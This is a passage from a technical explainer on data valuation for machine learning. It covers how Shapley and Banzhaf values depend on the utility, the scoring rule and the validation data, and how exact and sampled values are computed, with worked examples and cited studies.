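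- the scale of the error in regression, mean squared error or its square root;
- the cost of a false alarm in classification. The score was the true positive rate minus a penalty times the false positive rate, and the penalty ranged from 1 to 1.5.

To compare payments, the Shapley values were rescaled so that the average contributor received one unit. On the credit dataset, changing only the small-subset threshold could move the median contributor's payment by about 5 units, and some contributors' by up to 15. These figures are the gaps between each contributor's best and worst thresholds, so no single change of threshold would move everyone that far. If the full model is only slightly better than an untrained one, the unit is also tiny, and a modest change in accuracy can amount to several units.

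Filters were less sensitive to these choices. When a filter dropped the 10% of points with the lowest values, between 2% and 5% of all points were kept or dropped depending on the choices, which is equivalent to between a fifth and a half of the number the filter removes. Banzhaf rankings barely changed with the threshold, as expected from their weights, but they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when the error scale or the penalty for false alarms changed.

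### A valuer who wants a particular result

Diehl and Wilson warn of a bad-faith search among utility functions. Outsiders would find such a search hard to detect because every candidate function is reasonable in itself. The search also takes little more computation than an honest valuation.

The valuer can test different small-subset thresholds after training models on a sample of subsets only once. For each point and each subset size, the valuer records the average score with the point and without it. To try another threshold, the valuer replaces the averages for sizes below it with the empty set's score and recomputes the sums.

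To find the penalty for false positives that gives a group of data points the largest total value, a valuer needs to check only the smallest and largest penalties permitted. Because semivalues are linear, the group's total is its value for true positives minus the penalty times its value for false positives. The total therefore changes linearly with the penalty and is largest at one end of the permitted range. In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, a valuer could raise the total of a randomly chosen tenth of the data, and the gains of some members did not simply cancel the losses of others.

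An honest valuer can use the same shortcuts to report how much each payment depends on the design choices. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) proposes publishing data values with a card that states their intended use and the design choices behind them. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough while the valuer can still choose the utility function. They suggest that the parties agree on the function or that a regulator limit the options.

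### Accuracy against F1

Scoring rules also differ in what they count as success. F1, a common alternative to accuracy, ignores correctly identified negatives and suits data in which positives are rare. Suppose 5 of 50 test points are positive. A model that labels everything negative has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0. If adding one training example leads the model to label 8 points positive, 3 of them correctly, accuracy falls to 0.86 but F1 rises to 0.46. The example's marginal contribution is therefore −0.04 under accuracy and 0.46 under F1.

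Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, tested how often this happens in eight datasets, with 100 training points and 50 test points from each. They used the same logistic regression and the same sampled orders of the training points for both rules, so any difference had to come from the scoring. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between values under accuracy and under F1. The correlation is the share of pairs of points that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

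| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

The choice of scoring rule hardly matters on the Breast data, but on the Credit data the Shapley rankings from the two rules put nearly three quarters of all pairs in opposite orders. Tamine and colleagues conclude that data values are not a reliable guide in such a case, since neither rule is more correct than the other.

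However, the scoring rule does not always matter more than the model. On the Breast data, replacing the logistic regression with a neural network changed the Shapley ranking more (Spearman correlation of 0.62) than replacing accuracy with F1 did (0.99), although randomness in the network's training accounts for some of the larger change.

### The geometric picture

Tamine and colleagues explain the table with a picture. Let λ be the share of test points that are positive and that the model labels positive, γ the share that it labels positive, rightly or wrongly, and π the share that really are positive. Then

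accuracy = 1 − π + 2λ − γ

F1 = 2λ / (π + γ)

Both λ and γ can serve as utilities, so each training point has a value for each. Because semivalues are linear and constants cancel, a point's value under accuracy is exactly twice its λ value, minus its γ value. F1 is a ratio, so Tamine and colleagues replace it, and other rules like it, with a linear approximation around λ = γ = 0, which for F1 is 2λ/π.

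We can plot each training point as a dot, with its value for λ on the horizontal axis and its value for γ on the vertical axis. A scoring rule is then an arrow from the origin, to (2, −1) for accuracy and (1, 0) for F1, and the ranking is the order of the dots in the arrow's direction. Changing the rule turns the arrow, and two dots swap ranks when the arrow turns past a right angle to the line between them. If the dots form a round cloud, almost any turn swaps some of them. If they lie on one line through the origin, the order stays the same until the arrow turns past a right angle to that line, and then it reverses.

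This gives a measure of robustness, which is the average angle the arrow must turn before a given number of pairs swap, divided by the maximum possible, 45 degrees. On the Credit data, 500 of the 4,950 pairs swap after an average turn of about 4 degrees under Shapley and about 37 degrees under Banzhaf. The arrows for accuracy and F1 are about 27 degrees apart. Computing the measure requires no further training once the values for λ and γ are known.

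The approximation can wrongly predict that two rules will agree. Recall, the share of real positives that a model finds, is λ/π, so its arrow points the same way as the arrow for F1, and under the approximation the two rules should produce the same ranking. But on the Titanic data, the Shapley ranking under accuracy has a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking under recall and −0.19 with the ranking under F1, so the recall and F1 rankings differ. The picture is useful as a warning, but anyone who cares about two particular rules should compare their rankings directly.

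Under Banzhaf, the dots lie close to a single line in all the datasets. On the Titanic data, a point's effects on λ and γ were most closely aligned in medium-sized subsets, which Banzhaf weights most heavily. The alignment was weaker in very small and very large subsets, which Shapley counts as much as medium-sized ones. On the Breast data, the alignment was strong at every size, so all the semivalues did well.

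Banzhaf values are not always more stable than Shapley values when the scoring rule changes. On the Pol data, the correlation between values computed with accuracy and with F1 was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley, even though Banzhaf had higher average robustness there. That average covers all directions, so Shapley can still be more stable for a particular pair of rules. There were more exceptions with log-loss, which scores a model's predicted probabilities and penalizes confident mistakes. Log-loss is outside the family of rules that the picture covers. Between accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf had the higher correlation on only three of the eight datasets, and on the CPU data its correlation was −0.53, against 0.55 for Shapley.

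### The validation set

The values also depend on the validation data used to calculate the score. In the three-point example, if a measurement error moves the validation point at 1 to 2.5, the nearest-neighbour model trained on all three points gets it wrong. A's Shapley value falls from 7/24 to 4/24 and B's from 4/24 to 1/24, while C's stays at 1/24, although the training data and the model have not changed.

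Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found the same tendency in larger datasets. They added random noise to the features of the validation points, as a data owner might do to protect privacy, and calculated Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model. As the noise increased, the values moved closer to zero and fewer of them were positive, although random noise might be expected to push values up as often as down.

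Noise changes which training points are nearest to a validation point, and the nearest points get most of the credit or blame for its prediction. Near the boundary between classes, the neighbours have mixed labels, so reshuffling them makes positive and negative contributions cancel out. For points far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same but the credit spreads differently, and Shen and colleagues attribute most of the loss of positive values to these points.

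A proposed correction treats the two kinds of validation point separately. It stretches each group's contributions to the spread they had without noise, then shifts all the values until the original share is positive. On six real datasets, the corrected values matched the originals much better in spread and in the number of positive values. But the correction is designed to match these two quantities and takes its targets from the clean validation set, so the match is weak evidence that individual points regain their proper values. Anyone who has the clean set could also compute the values from it directly.

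### When the highest values make the best training set

People often use data values to choose a smaller training set by keeping the k points with the highest values. Whether this works also depends on the utility function. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each owner has data from a different source, and every source adds 1/3 to the score. In the other, owners 1 and 2 have the same data from the first two sources, and owner 3 has data from the third.

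| Owners whose data the model uses | Score if each has a different source | Score if 1 and 2 have the same data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford data from two owners should avoid the pair of 1 and 2 in the second case, but the Shapley values don't show this. For any dataset of n points, the Shapley calculation reduces the scores of all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets to n numbers. Wang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the utility, no method that uses only the Shapley values is guaranteed to beat a coin flip at telling which of two subsets is better. The same holds for LOO and Banzhaf values. This result covers the worst case over every conceivable utility function,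 and real utility functions have more structure.

They also identify a class of utilities for which the highest Shapley values always form the best subset, whatever its size. Each point i has a fixed weight w(i), and the utility has the form

U(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of w(i) over the points in S)

where f is any increasing function. They call such utilities "monotonically transformed modular" functions. Swapping a point for one with a larger weight can never lower the score, so the Shapley ranking follows the weights, and the k largest weights give the largest sum. Replacing f with another increasing function changes nothing in this argument. For these utilities, then, the choice between a squared error and its root cannot reverse any two points.

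Kernel classifiers have this form when there is a single validation point. Each training point votes on the prediction, and the strength of its vote depends on its similarity to the validation point. The weight is the strength of the vote, positive if the vote is for the right answer and negative if not. With many validation points, the same training point can have a large weight for one and a small weight for another, so the total score may not have this form.

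A weaker condition is enough when the data mix good and bad points. If there are k good points, and replacing a bad point with a good one never makes the model worse, then the k highest-valued points form the best training set of that size. Wang and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression matched this prediction. When many labels were wrong, the points with the highest Shapley values were about as good a training set as the best of 50,000 random ones, or better. When all the labels were clean, they did little better than an average random choice and sometimes worse.

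To predict how well selection will work, Wang and colleagues fit a function of the required form to subset scores already computed for the Shapley estimate, then measure how much of the variation in those scores it misses. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different shares of wrong labels, selection worked better when the fit was closer. When the fit was poor, selection sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. The measure is also less dependable for comparing datasets from different fields.

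Duplicates weakened selection by value in Bai and Zhi's experiment, and they can make it fail even when more data never hurts and each point adds less as the dataset grows. In *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026) construct a nearest-neighbour problem with these properties. The data form groups of k identical points, and one group is slightly more valuable than the rest. Selecting the k points with the highest Shapley values picks only that group, which is worth no more than a single point from it. One point from each of k other groups would be worth almost k times as much. A guarantee for selection by value becomes possible again if every point keeps a fixed fraction of its stand-alone contribution however much other data is present. Patel and colleagues therefore advise removing duplicates first, then checking that the data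 cover all the relevant cases, and only then selecting by value.

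## How many trainings exact values need

The three-point example has only eight subsets, but the number of trainings grows with the dataset, and much faster for Shapley values than for leave-one-out (LOO) values. Computing the LOO values of n examples takes n + 1 trainings, one on the full dataset and one without each example. Exact Shapley values require the utility of all 2ⁿ subsets, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 trainings because the empty subset needs none. The Banzhaf value and any other semivalue that gives some weight to every subset size require the same number.

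If one training takes a minute, the times are roughly as follows.

| Training examples | All LOO values | All exact Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11 minutes | 17 hours |
| 20 | 21 minutes | 2 years |
| 30 | 31 minutes | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 × 10²⁹⁵ years |

Better hardware hardly changes this. In the same time, a thousand computers working in parallel can handle only about ten more examples than one computer can. Models train faster on small subsets, and the average subset contains half the data, but if that halves the total time, adding one example doubles it again.

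### Why every subset counts

If the learning algorithm and the scoring rule are black boxes, a valuer can ask for the utility of any subset but knows nothing else about how the utilities arise. No procedure can then compute exact Shapley values without the utility of every subset. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that changing the payoff of any one coalition changes the Shapley value of every player.

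This follows from the Shapley formula, which gives the utility of every subset a nonzero weight in each example's value. The weight is positive if the example is in the subset, because the utility is then the score after it joined, and negative otherwise, because the utility is then the score before it joins. If the model trained on A and C in the three-point example had an accuracy of 1 instead of 0.75, the values of A and C would each rise by 1/24 and the value of B would fall by 2/24. A valuer who skipped that training could not tell which set of values was right.

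Liben-Nowell and colleagues also prove a stronger result. Even if the valuer knows that more data never lowers the score, no procedure that looks at a polynomial number of utilities (n², say, or n¹⁰) can reliably tell whether a single example's value is zero. Because the proof counts utilities rather than computing steps, it doesn't rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

The proof hides one exceptional subset among a huge number of ordinary ones. With 20 examples, the value that the procedure fails to detect is less than a millionth of the full dataset's score, which is too small to matter in practice. The result rules out exact values but not useful estimates, so most practical methods sample the subsets.

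Knowing how the utilities arise can sometimes make exact Shapley values much faster to compute. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, compared two games with very short rules. In one, each pair of players has a number, and a coalition earns the sum of the numbers for all pairs within it. A player's Shapley value is then half the sum of the numbers for the pairs that include that player, which is quick to compute.

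In the other game, each player has a voting weight, and a coalition earns 1 if it holds more than half the total weight and 0 otherwise. Computing one coalition's payoff takes only addition, but computing the Shapley value is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast general method for such counting. A player with weight 1 turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if the coalition holds exactly half of the other players' total weight. In the cases that Deng and Papadimitriou construct, this player's Shapley value is a fixed multiple of the number of such coalitions, and counting them is known to be hard.

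The voting game closely resembles some classifiers, which make each prediction by a weighted vote of the training examples. Utilities that are quick to compute are therefore not enough to make exact values quick to compute. The utilities also need a structure that lets the valuer add up the contributions from many subsets at once.

### Valuing whole sources

The simplest way to cut the number of trainings is to value sources instead of single examples. The royalty scheme with four painters has 16 subsets to train on. The 22 UK Biobank centres have about 4.2 million, which would take eight years at a minute per training, or seven weeks at a second per training.

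Giving each data supplier a single value loses detail about individual records. If a hospital supplies 900 good records and 100 mislabelled ones, no one can use its value to find the mislabelled ones.

Grouping also changes the values of the other contributors, because it removes the subsets that contain only part of a source. Suppose B and C in the three-point example belong to one owner, who supplies both or neither. A's Shapley value falls from 7/24 to 6/24. The owner gets 6/24, whereas B and C valued separately would get 5/24 in total. So a contributor may gain by merging with another before the valuation. The grouped values seem right when each source supplies all of its data or none, as when a hospital either signs a contract or doesn't.

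### Leave-one-out from a single least-squares fit

For some models, the valuer can work out the result of a training without running it. Ordinary least squares is the classic case. Each record i has a list of variables x(i) and an outcome y(i), and the fitted weights θ give the prediction x(i)·θ. Let G be the sum of x(j)x(j)ᵀ over all the records. The weights are then G⁻¹ times the sum of x(j)y(j), and the fit supplies two numbers for each record:

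residual: e(i) = y(i) − x(i)·θ

leverage: h(i) = x(i)ᵀ G⁻¹ x(i)

The residual is the model's error on record i. The leverage, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the prediction for record i rises if that record's outcome rises by one unit.

Now let θ′ be the weights that a fit without record i would give, and let d be their error on record i. Put the record back, but replace its outcome with the prediction from θ′. These weights were already the best for the other records, and they have no error at all on this one, so they are also the best fit to the altered dataset. That dataset differs from the real one only in a single outcome, which is lower by d. Since the fitted weights depend linearly on the outcomes,

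θ′ = θ − G⁻¹ x(i) d

The prediction for record i therefore falls by h(i)·d when the record leaves, and the error on it grows by the same amount. This gives d = e(i) + h(i)·d, or d = e(i) / (1 − h(i)), and so

θ′ = θ − G⁻¹ x(i) · e(i) / (1 − h(i))

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the fit to the full dataset. For example, a line through the origin fitted to points at x = 1, 2 and 3 with outcomes 1, 2 and 6 has a slope of 23/14. The third point has a residual of 15/14 and a leverage of 9/14, so d is 3, and the slope without it is 23/14 − (3/14) × 3 = 1. This is correct because the first two points lie on the line y = x. The residual alone makes the third point look much less unusual than it is, because including the point in the fit moves the line towards it.

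For 1,000 records, the LOO values now need one training and 1,001 scorings. Cook's distance also uses the residual and the leverage. The formula fails only when the leverage is 1, which means the other records don't determine all the weights. It also works for ridge regression if the penalty is added to the diagonal of G and stays fixed. Retuning the penalty after removing a record gives a different model from the one the formula describes.

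Shapley values benefit less, because exact values still depend on all 2ⁿ subsets. A similar update gives the weights after a record is added, so moving from one subset to the next takes little computation. Jia and colleagues note that when a model can learn from examples one at a time, a single pass through the data gives all the marginal contributions for one arrival order. Logistic regressions and neural networks have no exact formula of this kind even for LOO, though influence functions can approximate the LOO values.

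### Shapley values from sorting

With nearest-neighbour models, the exponential count itself disappears. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found a way to compute every exact Shapley value by sorting the training points. They begin with a single validation point and define the utility as the share of the K nearest neighbours that vote for the right label:

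U(S) = (number of right labels among the K points of S nearest to the validation point) / K

Number the training points from 1 (nearest) to n (farthest), and let c(i) be 1 if point i has the right label and 0 if not. If n is at least K, the values are

Shapley(n) = c(n) / n

Shapley(i) = Shapley(i + 1) + [c(i) − c(i + 1)] / K × min(K, i) / i

The calculation starts at the farthest point and works inwards. The farthest point gets a vote only if fewer than K others arrived before it, which happens in K/n of all arrival orders. Its vote is worth c(n)/K, so its Shapley value is K/n times c(n)/K, or c(n)/n.

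The second line comes from applying the pairwise formula to points i and i + 1, with T again a subset that contains neither. No other training point ranks between them. If T already contains K nearer points, neither gets a vote. Otherwise, either one would get a vote and displace the same point, if any, so the scores differ by [c(i) − c(i + 1)]/K. In the pairwise average, T is equally likely to contain any number, from 0 to i − 1, of the points nearer than i, so it contains fewer than K of them with probability min(K, i)/i.

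The calculation uses only the order of the neighbours by distance from the validation point, not the distances themselves, because each of the K nearest has an equal vote.

Because Shapley values are linear, a training point's value for a whole validation set is the average of its values for the individual validation points. The calculation is short for the original three points with K = 1.

| Validation point | Training points, nearest first | A | B | C |
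| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (negative) | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (negative) | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (positive) | B, A, C | −1/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 8 (positive) | C, B, A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 11/24 | 8/24 | 5/24 |

In the third row, C is the farthest point and has the right label, so its value is 1/3. A has the wrong label, so its value is 1/2 lower than C's, or −1/6. B is the nearest point and has the right label, so its value is 1 higher than A's, or 5/6.

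Each of these averages is 4/24 higher than the value found earlier from all eight subsets, because Jia and colleagues score the empty set as 0, while the earlier calculation gave it 0.5, the score of a constant guess. The three points share the extra 0.5 equally.

The running time for each validation point is proportional to n log n, the time it takes to sort n distances. With 1,000 training points, that is about 10,000 steps, instead of a calculation over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million points, and the exact one was up to a thousand times faster than estimating the values by sampling. LOO values have an even simpler formula, given by Wu and colleagues. Each of the K nearest points gets [c(i) − c(K + 1)]/K, because removing it brings point K + 1 into the nearest K, and all other points get zero.

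### Subsets with fewer than K points

The utility above divides by K even when a subset has fewer than K points. With K = 5, a subset of one correctly labelled point scores 1/5, although a real nearest-neighbour model with only that point would give the right answer probability 1. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide by the number of neighbours present and give the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. Their recursion is longer but takes the same time. With K = 1 and two classes, it gives exactly the earlier values of 7/24, 4/24 and 1/24.

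For larger K, the convention also affects non-empty sets. One example has K = 2, two classes and three training points. The nearest point has the right label, the next has the wrong one, and the farthest has the right one.

| Training point | Dividing by K | Dividing by the neighbours present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest (right) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second (wrong) | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| Farthest (right) | 1/3 | 1/4 |

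Under the first convention, a wrong label does harm only when it displaces a correct one, which doesn't happen in small subsets. Under the second, it can lower the share of correct votes even in small subsets. This may be why Wang and Jia's version was better at finding mislabelled points on most of the datasets they tested.

### How far the sorting trick extends

Wang and Jia describe nearest neighbours as the only commonly used model for which anyone can compute exact Shapley values efficiently. Even small changes to the model can make the computation much slower. If nearer neighbours get heavier votes, a point's effect depends on exactly which other neighbours are present. The method of Jia and colleagues then takes time proportional to n^K for n points and K neighbours, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 1,000 points and five neighbours.

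Later work has removed much of this computation. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) allows only a limited set of vote weights and scores the final prediction as right or wrong, which turns the task into a counting problem that takes time proportional to n². *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) reduces the time to nearly proportional to n for weighted regression and for classifiers scored by the share of the vote weight given to the right label.

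Grouping points by source reduces the number of trainings for most models, but it can make nearest-neighbour values harder to compute. When m sellers each own several points, the exact method of Jia and colleagues takes time proportional to m^K, where K is the number of neighbours, because adding one seller's data can replace several neighbours at once. With 1,000 sellers and five neighbours, this is again about 10¹⁵ steps, although valuing a million individual points would be easy. When K = 1, only each seller's nearest point matters, so sorting works as before.

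### Training only on the points that matter

In a large dataset, distant points have small values. Jia and colleagues prove that ranking only the nearest 100 training points (or the nearest K, if K is larger) and assigning zero to the rest gets every value right to within 0.01. *Local Shapley* applies the same idea to other kinds of model, using only subsets of each prediction's "support set", the training points that can influence that prediction.

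The support set follows from the model's structure. For weighted nearest neighbours, the experiments used the 2K nearest points. For a decision tree, they used the points that reached the node just above the prediction's leaf. For a support vector machine, they used every point above a similarity threshold. For a graph neural network, which predicts something about one node from the nodes linked to it, they used all nodes within two links of that node.

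A support set of 10 points has 1,024 subsets, however large the full dataset is. But using only the support set changes the values, because points outside it get zero. In the three-point example, keeping only the two nearest training points for each validation point gives values of 12/24, 9/24 and 3/24, compared with 11/24, 8/24 and 5/24 from the full recursion. C's value falls because it no longer includes credit for correct predictions when A and B are both absent.

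The method also trains on each distinct subset only once. It reuses the trained model to value every point in a support set, and for every test prediction whose support set contains that subset. *Local Shapley* proves that no exact method can use fewer trainings for the same support sets. The proof uses the argument that applies to any black box, which is that a subset nobody trains on could have any score.

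Even so, each point added to a support set doubles its number of subsets, so the timed experiments used only a sample of them. The table compares this approach with ordinary sampling from the whole dataset.

| Model | Trainings with ordinary sampling | Trainings with *Local Shapley* | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 1,126 million | 0.9 million | 2,400 times shorter |
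| Support vector machine | 81.7 million | 0.4 million | 400 times shorter |
| Graph neural network | 28.2 million | 1.7 million | 28 times shorter |
| Decision tree | 2.8 million | 0.2 million | 13 times shorter |

The correlation between the local values and ordinary Shapley values ranged from about 0.52 for the graph neural network to 0.84 for weighted nearest neighbours. For the graph neural network, the rank correlation was only 0.38. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the ordinary values were estimates and the network's training was random. Larger support sets improve the correlation. For weighted nearest neighbours, it rose from 0.44 with one point in each set to 0.90 with 20, and going from 10 points to 20 took hardly any extra time.

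Under an assumption about how outside points interact with those in the support set, the paper also proves a limit on the error. Each outside point can change a given example's marginal contribution by at most some amount, and the error is at most half the sum of these amounts, because an outside point comes before the example in only half of all orders. For a neural network the sum may be large, since every training example helps set parameters that all predictions share.

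Someone who only wants a smaller training set may not care much whether the values agree with ordinary Shapley values. When weighted nearest neighbours used only the highest-valued tenth of the data, accuracy was about 70% with local values from 10-point support sets and 60% with ordinary ones. The paper attributes the advantage to more stable rankings.

### What the shortcuts hold fixed

Each of these methods saves time by fixing the learning algorithm. The regression formula requires squared error and a fixed penalty, and the sorting recursion requires one value of K and one way of ranking distances. *Local Shapley* keeps the hyperparameters the same for every subset and takes its support sets from a model trained once on all the data. The results are values for that model, even if whoever computes them plans to train a different one.

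A nearest-neighbour model resembles a neural network more closely when it measures distances with that network's features, but Wu and colleagues require the network to have learned those features from data other than the training points being valued. Otherwise each training point affects even the subsets that exclude it, because it helped shape the features.

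## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets

A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so a random sample of them is enough to estimate it. This allows training models on only some of the subsets, with some error in the estimate.

### Shuffling the data and adding one point at a time

The standard method, permutation sampling, follows the definition by arrival orders. The valuer shuffles the training points, then trains a model on the first point, on the first two, and so on up to the full dataset. A point's credit for that shuffle is the change in score when it is added. After m shuffles, a point's estimated value is the average of its m credits.

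In the three-point example with one nearest neighbour, averaging the credits over the arrival orders A, C, B and B, A, C from the first section gives 1/4 for A, 1/8 for B and 1/8 for C. The exact values are 7/24, 4/24 and 1/24. The estimate for C is three times too high, but the total is correct because the credits in every order add up to 1/2.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. A shuffle makes every arrival order equally likely, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all orders, so the expected credit from one shuffle is the Shapley value. Averaging over more shuffles only reduces the estimate's scatter around that value.

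Each shuffle takes up to n trainings, one per arrival. (The last one always uses the full dataset, so later shuffles can reuse its score.)

A simple refinement is to use each shuffle twice, forwards and backwards, so that a point that arrives early in one pass arrives late in the other. In the game from the previous section where each pair of players earns a fixed amount, one forward and one backward pass give the exact values, because each player arrives after every other player in one of the two passes. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves such a result for "bilinear" utilities, though it values input features rather than training data. A trained model's score usually depends on interactions among more than two points, so using both directions can reduce the error but won't remove it.

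### How many shuffles a guarantee takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If each number lies in an interval of width R, then

probability of an error of e or more ≤ 2·exp(−2me²/R²)

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a credit lies between −1 and 1 and R is 2. The right-hand side becomes 2·exp(−me²/2). To have all n values within e at once, with a probability of failure of at most d, it is enough that n times this quantity is no more than d. Solving for m gives

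m ≥ (2/e²)·ln(2n/d)

With 1,000 points, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, this is about 212,000 shuffles, or 2.1 × 10⁸ trainings. At a minute each, the trainings would take 400 years. Jia and colleagues use a stricter measure of error, the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all n points, which multiplies the number of shuffles by n.

Valuing fewer points would reduce the number of shuffles only slightly. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives the bound for a single point, which still comes to about 74,000 shuffles. The permitted error matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of shuffles.

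Even an error of 0.01 is too large to rank typical points. The 1,000 values add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.001. Two points are guaranteed to be ranked correctly only if their values differ by more than 0.02, which is at least twenty times the average. If every value were between −0.01 and 0.01, assigning zero to every point without any training would also meet the guarantee. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take 2.1 × 10¹² trainings.

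### Why the bound is pessimistic

Hoeffding's inequality covers even the worst case, where credits vary between −1 and 1. In practice, adding one example rarely changes the accuracy that much, especially when the model has already been trained on hundreds of others. The average's typical error, called the standard error, is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a point's credits.

Suppose the point in position j of a shuffle can change the score by at most 1/j. All n positions are equally likely, so the average squared credit is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)/n, or about 1.64/n. For 1,000 points, σ is then at most 0.04, and 1,640 shuffles bring the standard error down to 0.001. If the credits could instead range from −1 to 1, this would take up to a million shuffles. But 1,640 shuffles still require 1.6 million trainings, and the error is about as large as the average value.

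Some learning algorithms have such a limit. An algorithm is "uniformly stable" if removing one of k training points changes the loss on any example by at most c/k, for some constant c. Regularised regression and support vector machines are usually uniformly stable. Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, use this property to sample each subset size separately. The number of subsets of size k they must sample for each point is proportional to 1/k². With c = 1 and the same error and failure probability as above, they need about 2,120 subsets of size 10 but 21 of size 100. Neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent satisfy only a weaker condition, which limits the average change over the random choices in training.

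### Stopping each shuffle early

If the points added late in a shuffle hardly change the score, we can skip them. Ghorbani and Zou do this in truncated Monte Carlo, which they use in most of their experiments. They first score a model trained on the full dataset and set a tolerance. In each shuffle, once the score is within this tolerance of the full dataset's score, they stop training and give the remaining points zero credit for that shuffle.

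Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the bootstrap, drawing new test sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the same model's score varies. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 test points, the standard deviation is about 0.013. They argue that there is no need to estimate values more precisely than this noise. That tolerance seems too loose, because two models tested on the same points share most of the noise, so the difference between their scores is more precise than either score.

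Truncation makes the estimate biased, and more shuffles don't remove the bias. With a tolerance of 0.3 in the three-point example, B's expected value drops from 4/24 to 2/24, while those of A and C stay the same. In the orders A, C, B and C, A, B, the accuracy is already 0.75 before B is added. This is within 0.3 of the full accuracy of 1, so the calculation stops and B is credited with 0 instead of 1/4. The total lost is always less than the tolerance, but it can all come from one point, as it does here.

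Ghorbani and Zou compared the method with exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, using logistic regression, and found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995. On larger synthetic datasets, they stopped every shuffle after its first quarter. The resulting ranking had a correlation of around 0.8 with the one from full shuffles. Stopping there avoids three quarters of the trainings, and saves about fifteen sixteenths of the time if training time is proportional to the amount of data. They conclude that the bias can be negligible. A correlation of 0.8 is probably good enough for choosing which examples to inspect, but not for deciding how much to pay people for their data.

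Cutting at a fixed position in effect replaces the Shapley value with another semivalue (apart from scale) that gives no weight to subsets above a certain size. Watson and colleagues deliberately do something similar with their "δ-Shapley" value, which uses only a band of small to medium sizes. It also leaves out the smallest subsets, because models trained on them are so poor that their scores are mostly noise. It had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 with ordinary estimates and was up to 9.9 times faster to compute.

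### Group testing

In permutation sampling, each training run helps estimate the values of at most two points, the one just added and the one added next. Jia and colleagues wanted every run to help estimate all the values. They took the idea from group testing, which finds defective items by testing them in pools rather than one at a time.

Their method draws a subset size k between 1 and n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), and then a random subset of that size. It trains a model on the subset, records the score, and repeats this T times. To compare points i and j, it adds up the scores of the subsets that contain i but not j, subtracts the scores of those that contain j but not i, and multiplies the result by Z/T, where

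Z = 2·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The probabilities make the expected result equal to Shapley(i) − Shapley(j), as given by the pairwise formula. The last step is to find n values that fit all the estimated differences and add up to the full dataset's score.

Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, simplify this by adding an imaginary point that never changes any score. They prove that adding it leaves the other points' values unchanged. The imaginary point's Shapley value is zero, so the difference between a real point's value and the imaginary point's is the real point's value. The method now needs only n differences instead of n(n − 1)/2, with no fitting step afterwards. The imaginary point halves the number of trainings in the guarantee, which their tighter analysis had already cut by a factor of about eight.

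For 1,000 points and the same error and failure probability as before, the improved method needs about 6 million trainings, compared with 212 million for permutation sampling. But only about 13% of those 6 million trainings help to estimate any given point's value, because the subset must contain either that point or the imaginary one, but not both.

The advantage has been hard to reproduce in practice. Jia and colleagues reported that group testing was several orders of magnitude faster than permutation sampling on large sets of dog and fish images. But Wang and Jia list four later studies, including one of their own, in which it was not noticeably more accurate. The speedup may reflect the number of trainings each guarantee requires, and the guarantee for permutation sampling is especially pessimistic.

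Wang and Jia's explanation is that permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, while group testing has to estimate small differences from large scores. If most scores are around 0.8, group testing needs roughly 19 million training runs to reach a standard error of 0.001 with 1,000 points. Permutation sampling needs at most 1.6 million if adding the point in position j changes the score by no more than 1/j.

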